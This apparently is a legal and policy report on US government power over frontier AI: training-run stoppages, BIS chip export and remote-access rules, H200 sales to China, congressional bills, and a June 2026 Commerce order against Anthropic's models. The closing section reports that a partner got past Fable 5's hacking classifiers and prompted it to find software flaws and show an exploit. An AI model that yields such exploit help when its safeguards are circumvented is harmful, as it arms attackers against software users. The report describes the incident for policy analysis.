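Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson are harder to predict. Gorsuch points out in his concurrence that Kagan and Sotomayor had read other broad statutes generously, including ones the government used to require vaccination for 84 million workers and to suspend evictions during the pandemic. Jackson, who joined the Court in 2022, took the same approach to the cancellation of student debt. They might give a President acting on AI safety more room than one imposing tariffs, but they would still have to find a foreign interest in the property.

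### Could a President stop a domestic training run today?

A President probably could not lawfully stop a training run by an unwilling American developer that used its own chips and had no significant foreign involvement. No federal statute clearly gives that power, and the argument for reading one broadly enough to provide it would be weakest in peacetime. The President could still demand information, slow the run or make it costly to continue.

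| Power | What a President could do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| DPA survey power | Demand reports and inspect premises | Does not allow a stop |
| DPA priority orders | Take computing time for government work | Government must pay; developer may find other chips |
| DPA allocation | Withhold chips from developers that fail safety conditions | Little precedent; must promote national defence |
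| DPA voluntary agreements | Protect companies that agree to pause | Needs their consent |
| IEEPA | Block foreign money, customers or partners | Needs a foreign interest and a declared emergency |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Close or seize certain electronic devices | Never used; written for radio equipment |
| Federal contract terms | Require contractors to follow safety rules | Developer can give up the contracts |
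| Consumer protection law | Sue over unfair or deceptive practices | Slow, and designed for harm to consumers |

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is the only one of these that mentions closing anything. In a war or declared emergency, the President can close or seize devices that emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and are suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Computer chips emit radiation in that range, so the Institute for Law & AI considers whether the section might cover a data centre, but thinks such a use unlikely. The wording about navigation fits a radio beacon, and a court would have to ignore most of it to let the President close a data centre.

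Consumer protection law comes closer to providing a precedent. The Federal Trade Commission has settled cases by requiring companies to delete models built with illegally collected data, and it can act against likely harm as well as past harm. But those cases concerned data that companies had already misused, and the commission normally proceeds against one company at a time. It would have difficulty showing that an unfinished, unsold model was likely to injure consumers in a way they could not avoid.

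Contract terms may be the most practical form of pressure. Courts give Presidents considerable freedom over federal purchasing if the terms have a reasonably close connection to economy and efficiency. The government could refuse to buy from developers that train above a certain size without outside tests, and could tell its other contractors not to deal with them. The institute thinks the second step is novel but would probably survive in court. A developer that valued the training run more than its government business could still go ahead.

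An unlawful order could also pause training until a court blocked it. Truman seized the steel mills on April 8, 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him almost eight weeks later, on June 2. An AI developer might persuade a judge to suspend an order within days, but judges could hesitate if the government said that the model might help someone make a biological weapon. An eight-week pause would lengthen a 98-day training run by more than half. It would give officials time to inspect the developer's safety tests or ask Congress for a new power, which some members have already proposed. Without such a law, the developer could resume training once it won in court.

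## Worldwide licensing and rented computing power, 2025 to 2026

Biden's 2023 order asked AI developers and cloud companies for information. In its last week in office, his administration used export law to limit how much AI computing power most countries could buy. The Trump administration never enforced that rule, and in November 2026 replaced it with a narrower one about who may rent chips in foreign data centres. Both rules relied on ECRA, but the newer rule's legal basis is less certain because BIS had advised since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export.

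### A licence for every country

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on January 13, 2025, though exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it. Exporters already needed licences to send advanced AI chips to China, most of the Middle East and some other countries. The rule extended this requirement to the whole world, then relaxed it for favoured countries.

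Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes the rule's three tiers of countries. The top tier contained 18 close allies, which faced few limits. The bottom tier contained China and the other countries under an American arms embargo, to which officials would continue to refuse almost all sales. All other countries, including Poland, a NATO member, were in the middle tier, and BIS capped the computing power that each could import. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or roughly 1,700 advanced chips, needed no licence.

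Large data centre operators could apply for approval in advance. An operator approved for several countries had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between those countries. An operator from a top-tier country could keep no more than a quarter of its AI computing power outside that tier.

The stated aim was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accepted security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. A worldwide licence requirement also addressed a weakness in the earlier rules. If only some countries need a licence, a Chinese buyer can order through a country that doesn't, and BIS has to keep adding countries after the chips have shipped.

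The rule also created export category 4E091, the first for model weights. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not published weights. This would have given BIS some control over rented computing power, because a foreign customer that trained such a model on an American cloud would have needed a licence to export the weights. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) reports that a cloud company could be liable for helping a customer export a model illegally, so the company was supposed to ask about the customer's plans.

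Chip companies and allied governments protested. The rule required friendly countries to get US permission to build data centres, and it gave countries that wanted more than their cap a reason to look for another supplier. In May 2025, just before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. At the same time, it warned that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere could violate American export law, which made Huawei less attractive as the obvious alternative supplier.

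The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this left companies unsure about the parts that only repeated older guidance. BIS had issued the rule without prior public comment, and later officials could abandon it just as easily by telling enforcement staff to ignore it.

### Renting what China could not buy

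By then Chinese companies were using chips they could not buy by renting time on them in other countries. In October 2023 BIS had required a licence to send advanced chips to any country if they were "for an entity" based in China or another D:5 country, but it did not say whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that rented time on it. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. The National Law Review (2026) attributes this mainly to data centres that sold computing time to China, and partly to smuggling.

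When BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, it warned about rentals but did not ban them. It said chip suppliers should treat a cloud company's training of models for Chinese customers as a sign of possible weapons or military intelligence work. BIS could add a foreign company to the Entity List for training a model with such uses for a Chinese customer. In January 2026 BIS also began requiring applicants for certain chip licences to list remote users linked to China, Russia and six other places, but ordinary commercial rentals continued.

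### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026, followed by a 60-day comment period. BIS (2026) said the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale interprets this odd wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing the rule. ECRA gives the Commerce Secretary the power to issue such rules, but since BIS issued this one itself, the drafting history probably doesn't affect its validity.

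An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre gives or will give certain customers access to more than 12 million TPP. Those customers are companies based in Macau or a D:5 country, and their subsidiaries anywhere. The threshold applies to the combined total for all the chips involved, including those in separate data centres that pool their work over a network. BIS considers applications case by case, whereas it presumes denial for most direct sales to China.

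"Knowledge" of a forbidden use includes awareness that one is highly probable. The exporter must find out how the data centre checks its customers and their owners, and if the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. The rule also covers a customer outside the D:5 countries that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. Providing a model might include giving access to a hosted one.

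The licence requirement can also arise long after a chip is delivered. Suppose a Spanish data centre lawfully buys 2,000 H100s to serve European banks, and a year later leases 1,000 of them (about 15.8 million TPP) to a Chinese laboratory. The chips stay in the same racks under the same operator, but ECRA covers exports and also "in-country transfers", which it defines as changes in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. BIS regards the lease as a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one, so the operator needs a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that this applies even if the operator had no part in the original import.

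Under this rule, a data centre in Virginia could sign the same lease without a licence, because its chips have never left the United States and an in-country transfer has to take place in a foreign country. An American company's data centre in Spain would not be exempt.

A data centre that was already supplying "significant" computing power to D:5 companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Because applying by then isn't enough, a slow reply from BIS could end the service without a refusal, much as Acheson's committee stopped Japan's oil in 1941 by leaving applications unanswered.

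Advance notice of controls does less harm with rented computing power than with chip sales. Chinese buyers could use a warning to stockpile chips, but rental customers can't store computing time. They can only hurry to finish training a model, whose weights they keep when the lease ends. A government that wants to preserve leverage therefore has a better case for allowing rentals than sales, provided it can accept the models trained in the meantime.

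Exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever the use, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion to forbidden buyers. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The Commerce Secretary can add countries, and BIS says it may penalise governments that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions. These controls keep some of the Diffusion Rule's method but apply it to places where officials already suspect diversion.

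The data centre rule exempts computing used exclusively for recommender systems, which rank, filter or suggest products and content, as on shopping and social media sites. BIS thinks these systems pose less of a threat. A system that generates new content does not qualify, and the exporter must report the arrangement. However, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) found that the rule's introduction contradicts its text by saying that operators serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days. The exemption will also be hard to police, because the same chips can rank videos one week and train a language model the next.

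**Chip factories.** A Chinese company could also design its own AI chips and have a foreign factory make them. The rule leaves factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is not meant for a data centre and so needs no licence. This also affects some friendly countries, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for Israeli chip designers that do not already have BIS approval.

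The November rule also repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, so the EAR no longer have a category for model weights.

| | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where chips need a licence | Worldwide, with exceptions by country | Data centres abroad serving D:5 companies above the limit; five named countries; older controls on China and others |
| National caps | Yes, in the middle tier | No |
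| Main computing limit | 26.9 million TPP a year per customer without a licence | 12 million TPP available to D:5 companies |
| Model weights | Closed models above 10^26 operations | No category |
| Time to comply | About four months for most provisions | None for new shipments; 30 days for goods on the way; 90 days for existing services |
| Result | BIS never enforced it | In force since November 19, 2026 |

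### What 12 million TPP can train

Dividing TPP by the bit length gives operations per second, so for 16-bit numbers the limit comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17

The National Law Review gives the H100 a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the limit. At 40 percent of top speed, they would perform:

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17 operations per second

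To reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in both 4E091 and Biden's 2023 order, they would need:

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 10.6 years

Training with 8-bit numbers could halve the time to five years, but that is still far too long for a useful training run. BIS therefore can't have chosen the limit to identify single data centres that could train the largest models. The cluster threshold in Biden's order was 133 times higher.

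The low limit makes more sense as a control on computing power in general. BIS says it wants to prevent the "training or running" of advanced models, and a few hundred chips are enough to adapt an existing model or serve it to many users. A low limit also makes it harder to assemble a large training run from small rentals. A company seeking the equivalent of 30,000 H100s would have to rent about 40 blocks of chips, each just under the limit, from data centres that did not pool their work. Training one model across them would be very slow. If the operators linked the sites to speed up training, the sites would be counted together under the rule.

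Running a finished model is easier to divide among sites than training one, since each site can answer different users. A Chinese company could still run a model on many small blocks rented from unconnected operators, so the rule probably restricts training more than use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also finds it unclear whether an operator must add together what it rents to separate Chinese customers.

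WilmerHale calls the limit notably low and compares it with the 26.9 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule allowed without a licence. The comparison is loose, because the older limit applied to one customer's purchases in a year and the new one applies to what D:5 companies can use at a data centre. The limit will become stricter in practice as chips improve, since it takes 758 H100s to exceed it but only 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s. Cold War officials had the same problem with their limits on computers and had to keep raising them.

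### Is renting out a chip an export?

In January 2009, BIS (2009) answered an October 2008 inquiry about whether export rules applied to cloud computing. It said that providing computational capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. It would need a licence if it sent the customer controlled software or manuals, or knew that its service would directly assist certain work on missiles or on chemical or biological weapons. In 2014 a company asked BIS (2014) about programs that customers use online without downloading them. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS kept to its position.

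Opponents of the new rule can rely on that advice, and on what BIS and Congress did next. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA to let the Commerce Department control "remote access" as well as exports and transfers. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Opponents can also cite the debate, in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), where the sponsor, Michael Lawler, said that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Bill Huizenga, another supporter, said "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". If ECRA already covered rentals, much of the bill would be unnecessary. The Senate had not passed it when BIS issued the rule, and WilmerHale finds it unclear whether BIS has authority for all of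 the rule.

The best reply is that BIS is regulating chips, not the service of renting them out. Export rules have long depended on how the buyer will use the goods, and running a data centre that serves a Chinese laboratory is one such use. ECRA's definition of a transfer also includes a change of use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule as extending licensing to services provided through controlled items, but a condition on an item can affect a service without controlling services as such.

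The 2009 letter also partly supports BIS. At that time exporters could send certain computers abroad without a licence if they kept nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, in person or remotely. BIS said that this condition still applied when the owner used the computer for a cloud service, even though the service itself was outside the EAR. It made an exception for clouds in which nobody could tell which machine a customer was using. So BIS already accepted in 2009 that it could restrict who used exported hardware remotely.

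The bill's failure to become law so far is only weak evidence that BIS lacks power over remote access. Congress often passes laws to remove doubt about a power that an agency may already have, and Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, said only that existing law did not "explicitly" cover remote access. Congress also has not refused to grant this power, whereas it had refused to grant the seizure power before Truman seized the steel mills. The House passed the bill by a very large majority, and the Senate has not rejected it.

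The strength of BIS's authority probably depends on which part of the rule it is enforcing. Its authority is strong when an exporter ships new chips to a data centre it knows will serve Chinese companies above the limit. It is fairly strong when an operator switches existing chips to such customers, although a court might hesitate to find a "transfer" when the owner, building and machines stay the same.

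BIS's authority looks weak when a data centre continues to serve an existing Chinese customer, because nothing has crossed a border and neither the use nor the user has changed. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify the prohibition that a licence would lift in these cases. The threatened penalty has a stronger legal basis, because BIS can restrict future shipments of chips to the data centre. Most operators need new chips regularly, so the threat may be enough to make them comply.

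BIS's legal position is weakest when it applies its view to past conduct. It now says that the 2023 rule on chips "for an entity" in China always covered a data centre if a Chinese company was the buyer or used more than half of the computing power remotely, and that companies in breach should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". The words "for an entity" can have the meaning BIS gives them. But BIS had published general advice to the contrary, and in May 2025 it treated rentals for Chinese customers as a warning sign, without saying that many were already illegal. Courts are usually reluctant to let an agency punish conduct it had led people to think was lawful.

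Under ECRA, a company has little room to sue over any of these questions, though it could raise them in its defence if the government sought a penalty. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would not defer to BIS on what ECRA means. Chip sellers and data centre operators may prefer not to sue an agency whose licences they need.

The Remote Access Security Act would settle most of this for the future. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, remote access means use of a controlled item over a network by any "foreign person" somewhere other than where the item is, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. This is broader than the description in FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), which supports the bill as closing a loophole for foreign adversaries. The definition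 does not require the item to be abroad, so BIS could also require a licence for a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The Secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed but would not need their approval.

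## The H200 sales to China and Congress's attempt to constrain them

ECRA lets the executive branch drop a chip control as easily as impose one. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China if the US government got 25 percent of the proceeds. Congress did not vote on this decision or on the original controls of 2022. Members of both parties have since tried to take back some of the President's discretion, and by early December 2026 they were close to succeeding.

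### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the administration restricted the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 limits. It reversed that decision in July, and in August news reports described a deal that would give the US government a share of the revenue. China then told its companies not to buy H20s. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, suspects that Beijing wanted to protect its own chipmakers and hold out for something better.

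The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, which gives it nearly seven times the H20's TPP. According to American officials quoted in Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been working on export restrictions and thought Trump agreed with them. Then Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Trump and recommended the sales.

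David Sacks, a White House adviser, defended the policy by arguing that Chinese AI running on American chips gives the United States leverage, while a ban helps Huawei. Paul Scharre had made a similar case in 2023 for keeping China dependent. But the government lifted two restrictions in return for money, which made any threat to stop selling harder to believe.

### The January 2026 rule

BIS put the H200 decision into effect on January 15, 2026. For some chips it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, lists the main conditions:

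- The chip's TPP must be below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, does not.
- The total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the total shipped to American customers.
- The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
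- The chips must not go to military users, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample before the chips leave the United States.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States. A chip sent directly from the factory in Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial, so an H200 has to go through the United States first. When it arrives there for testing, the importer pays a 25 percent tariff, which Trump imposed by proclamation the day before the rule took effect.

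The volume cap is generous. Khawam reports an estimate that it would let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. That is roughly 14 billion TPP, six times the computing power of the million H20s that Nvidia shipped to China in 2024. The cap also rises with American sales, which are unrelated to how much computing power would be dangerous in Chinese hands.

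The conditions on customers are hard to enforce once the chips are in China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports that a congressional committee found that the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions and that Nvidia passed on comments from Alibaba and ByteDance, two likely buyers. The article also cites a Reuters report that a blacklisted Chinese university with close ties to the army bought H200s in October 2026.

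The committee also found that officials had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies by May 2026. Deliveries were probably much lower, because Beijing had told its companies to pause their orders. Nvidia has since said it has stopped selling H200s to China.

### Tariff, licence fee or export tax

The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) examines three legal objections to the 25 percent charge.

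**Section 232.** Trump imposed the tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Supreme Court has accepted that this power includes charging money, and it contrasted Section 232 with IEEPA in *Learning Resources*. But it is unclear whether this tariff adjusts imports at all. The Commerce Department had found that the United States depended too heavily on foreign chips, yet the proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products and public agencies. The tariff may therefore apply only to chips on their way abroad, which enter the United States only because BIS requires them to be tested there.

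The government could defend the tariff by arguing that it might still apply to some chips for domestic use, and that a company could avoid it by making its chips in the United States. Courts have also tended to defer to Presidents on Section 232, although they may do so less after *Loper Bright*.

Under ECRA, "no fee may be charged in connection with" an application for an export licence. The government can argue that the H200 charge is an import tariff under a different statute. The words "in connection with" seem broad enough to cover it anyway, but no court has interpreted them.

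The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and judges have read the ban broadly. The Supreme Court has used it to strike down taxes on shipping documents and on marine insurance for exports. It has allowed a general income tax on a company that mainly exported, because the tax did not single out exports. The government's best argument is that it collects the H200 charge when the chips are imported, but they are imported only to be exported again.

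The government may charge exporters a fee for a service, but the fee must be roughly proportionate to the service. A charge of 25 percent of a chip's value is out of proportion, especially when a private laboratory does the testing.

The second and third objections look stronger than the first, because both depend on why the government is charging the money, and Trump announced it as the price of the sales. The constitutional objection would also be the hardest to fix, because Congress could amend Section 232 or repeal ECRA's ban on fees but could not authorise an export tax.

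### Who could sue

A court may never decide these questions. Federal courts hear a case only from someone whom the policy has harmed and whom a ruling would help, a requirement called standing. A chip company that paid the 25 percent tariff would probably have standing. But if it won, the government could refuse its licences, and the company would rather pay the tariff than lose the sale. A citizen who fears that the chips will strengthen China's army would struggle to show a personal injury.

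In January 2026 two Nvidia shareholders sued in a Delaware state court, arguing that ECRA prohibits the payments. They asked only to see company records, so a victory would leave the arrangement in place. The Congressional Research Service concludes that if nobody with standing sues, the practical limit on such deals may depend on Congress.

### How the AI OVERWATCH Act would bind the President

Congress had already tried to constrain chip sales to China in October 2025, when the Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its version of the annual defence bill. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) explains that the act would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling to China. Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it, and negotiators left it out of the final bill that December. The exporter's promise about American supply in BIS's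 January rule is a weaker version of the same requirement.

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a different bill about ten days after Trump's H200 announcement. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would require a licence to sell buyers from China or another listed adversary any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some weaker chips with high density or fast memory. At least 30 days before approving a licence, BIS would have to send two congressional committees the application and several certifications, including that the buyer would not help China's military and that the sale would not reduce the American lead in computing power. Congress could block the sale by joint resolution during those 30 days. The bill would also cancel existing licences.

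The committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. The revision added a second, higher threshold, above which BIS would have to refuse every application. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren introduced in April, has the same two thresholds. The table compares the Senate bill with the January rule.

| Chip | TPP | January 2026 rule | Senate bill as introduced |
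|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | Case by case | Notice to Congress, because of its fast memory |
| H200 | About 15,800 | Case by case | Notice to Congress |
| B300 (Blackwell) | About 54,000 | Presumption of denial | Ban |
| A new chip first sold in 2027 | 5,000 | Case by case, if its memory is slow enough | Ban |

The last row covers chips designed to fit the rules. Nvidia could otherwise have made a new chip with a TPP of 20,900, so the bill bans any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 that meets or exceeds the lower threshold.

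The bill would also freeze all sales of covered chips until two weeks after the administration gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The administration could end the freeze sooner by writing the strategy quickly. But BIS could not change the thresholds until two years after that, and then only with the agreement of most of the agencies involved.

The certifications may constrain officials less than they seem to. The bill would add them to ECRA, so ECRA's exemption from ordinary judicial review would presumably apply, and only Congress could then respond to a doubtful certification.

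### Why a joint resolution rarely stops a sale

Mast modelled the 30-day review on the process Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions to block arms sales since then, none of which succeeded.

A joint resolution against a sale needs the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, as does a resolution to end an emergency under IEEPA. The arms sales law originally let Congress block a sale without the President's agreement, but in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court held that Congress could not bind the executive that way. Congress then switched to joint resolutions.

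A President who wants a sale will veto a resolution against it. If every member votes, an override takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so 34 senators are enough to save the sale. The timetable in Mast's original bill makes an override even harder, because the resolution has to become law within the 30 days. The President may take ten of those days, not counting Sundays, to decide whether to sign. That leaves less than three weeks for both chambers to pass the resolution and then override the veto. The bill borrows a fast-track procedure from the arms sales law to get a resolution to a vote in the Senate, but the President can still veto the resolution. Congress could still stop the sale later with an ordinary law, though by then the chips might have arrived.

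Khawam argues that the most important work on arms sales happens before the formal notice. The State Department tells the committees about a sale 20 to 40 days before that notice, and usually waits if a senior member objects. Both practices are voluntary, and in February 2025 the Trump administration ignored an objection and formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. A similar custom for chips would depend on cooperation from an administration that opposed the review.

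The ban on the strongest chips does not have this weakness, because a sale stays illegal unless Congress changes the law. Under the notice procedure, a sale goes ahead unless Congress can overcome a veto. Unlike the arms sales law, the bill has no emergency waiver. Khawam would have preferred the notice procedure for all chips, because a ban can outlast the reasons for it, as the 1998 satellite law arguably did. Darrell Issa, a Republican on the committee, made a related objection, quoted in Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*: "Congress is not a good regulator." Both have a point about flexibility. But if the aim is to keep a President from trading the control away, the notice procedure would mostly add delay and publicity, and only the ban would reliably prevent a sale.

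### Tracking chips after they are sold

Licence conditions on chip exports are hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. A version that Bill Huizenga offered in June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would start with an official assessment of which methods would work.

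One possible way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a signature that only it can produce. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot speed it up, so a chip in Shenzhen could not appear to be in the same city as a server in Singapore.

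Nvidia and other companies in an industry group objected that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. Nvidia weakened that objection on November 30, 2026, when it said it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to run its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track where processors are, for audits by the US government. It might still be easier to tamper with than a check built into the chip. Neither method would reveal that a Chinese company was renting a chip in Malaysia, because the chip would be where it was supposed to be.

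### The defence bill in December 2026

The House passed its version of the defence bill in July 2026 by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. That month Senate leaders added the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to their version. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks' website, reports that they shortened the ban on the strongest chips from two years to 18 months.

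The bills gained support in November, when Huang briefly resigned from Nvidia after admitting to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possible chip smuggling. American intelligence reportedly identified her as a Chinese spy. China denies this, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, Huang conceded under oath on December 1 that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China.

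On December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the leaders to approve including all three bills in the final text. Eastland, who reported this for Bloomberg, was told that the bills had changed little, although the MATCH Act would now require permission to service restricted machines in China instead of banning such service. As of December 5 the negotiators had not published the text and neither chamber had voted on it, so it was unclear whether the joint resolution had survived. The matching passage of the Senate bill, as introduced, required the 30-day wait but did not mention a resolution.

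The President cannot veto the chip measures without vetoing the whole defence bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, points out in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump wants the defence money, including funds for the war with Iran. Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. An override would be less certain this time, because the House vote in July was far short of two thirds. But Mint reports that the White House has signalled support for some of the chip measures, which makes a veto unlikely.

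The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that the White House also helped shape the AI OVERWATCH Act, adding provisions on Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. These provisions could give BIS a firmer legal basis for its November rule. The ban itself is consistent with Trump's statement that China should not have Blackwell chips. If the ban became law in December 2026 and lasted only 18 months, it would end in mid-2028, about seven months before Trump is due to leave office.

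## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before letting any foreign person use its two newest AI models. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to a model. Earlier controls had covered chips, or model weights that might leave the country. The government withdrew the order after 18 days, before any court had ruled on it.

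### From a voluntary system to a licence in ten days

On June 2 President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, asking agencies to set up a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models. A developer could show the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access, according to S&P Global (2026). The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of the order, begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the order expressly creates no licensing or clearance requirement. The Treasury and two security agencies had 60 days to set a classified threshold for the models the system would cover, as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains, so developers did not yet know what the threshold would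 be.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix security flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5's safety therefore depended heavily on its safeguards.

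Anthropic received the Commerce letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It was an is-informed letter, like the one Nvidia received in 2022. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes its main requirement, a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, unless they were permanent residents. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and by midnight it had disabled both models.

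Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. The letter also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Fable 5 stayed under the full restriction. Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with officials over when other Mythos 5 partners, including foreign ones, could regain access.

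### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's council of science advisers and formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case in a social media post on June 13. He said he had talked to people inside and outside the government. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his account. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had found a way around the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. In his telling, officials then imposed the control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. Sacks considered a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon serious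 by any definition.

The partner was Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them.

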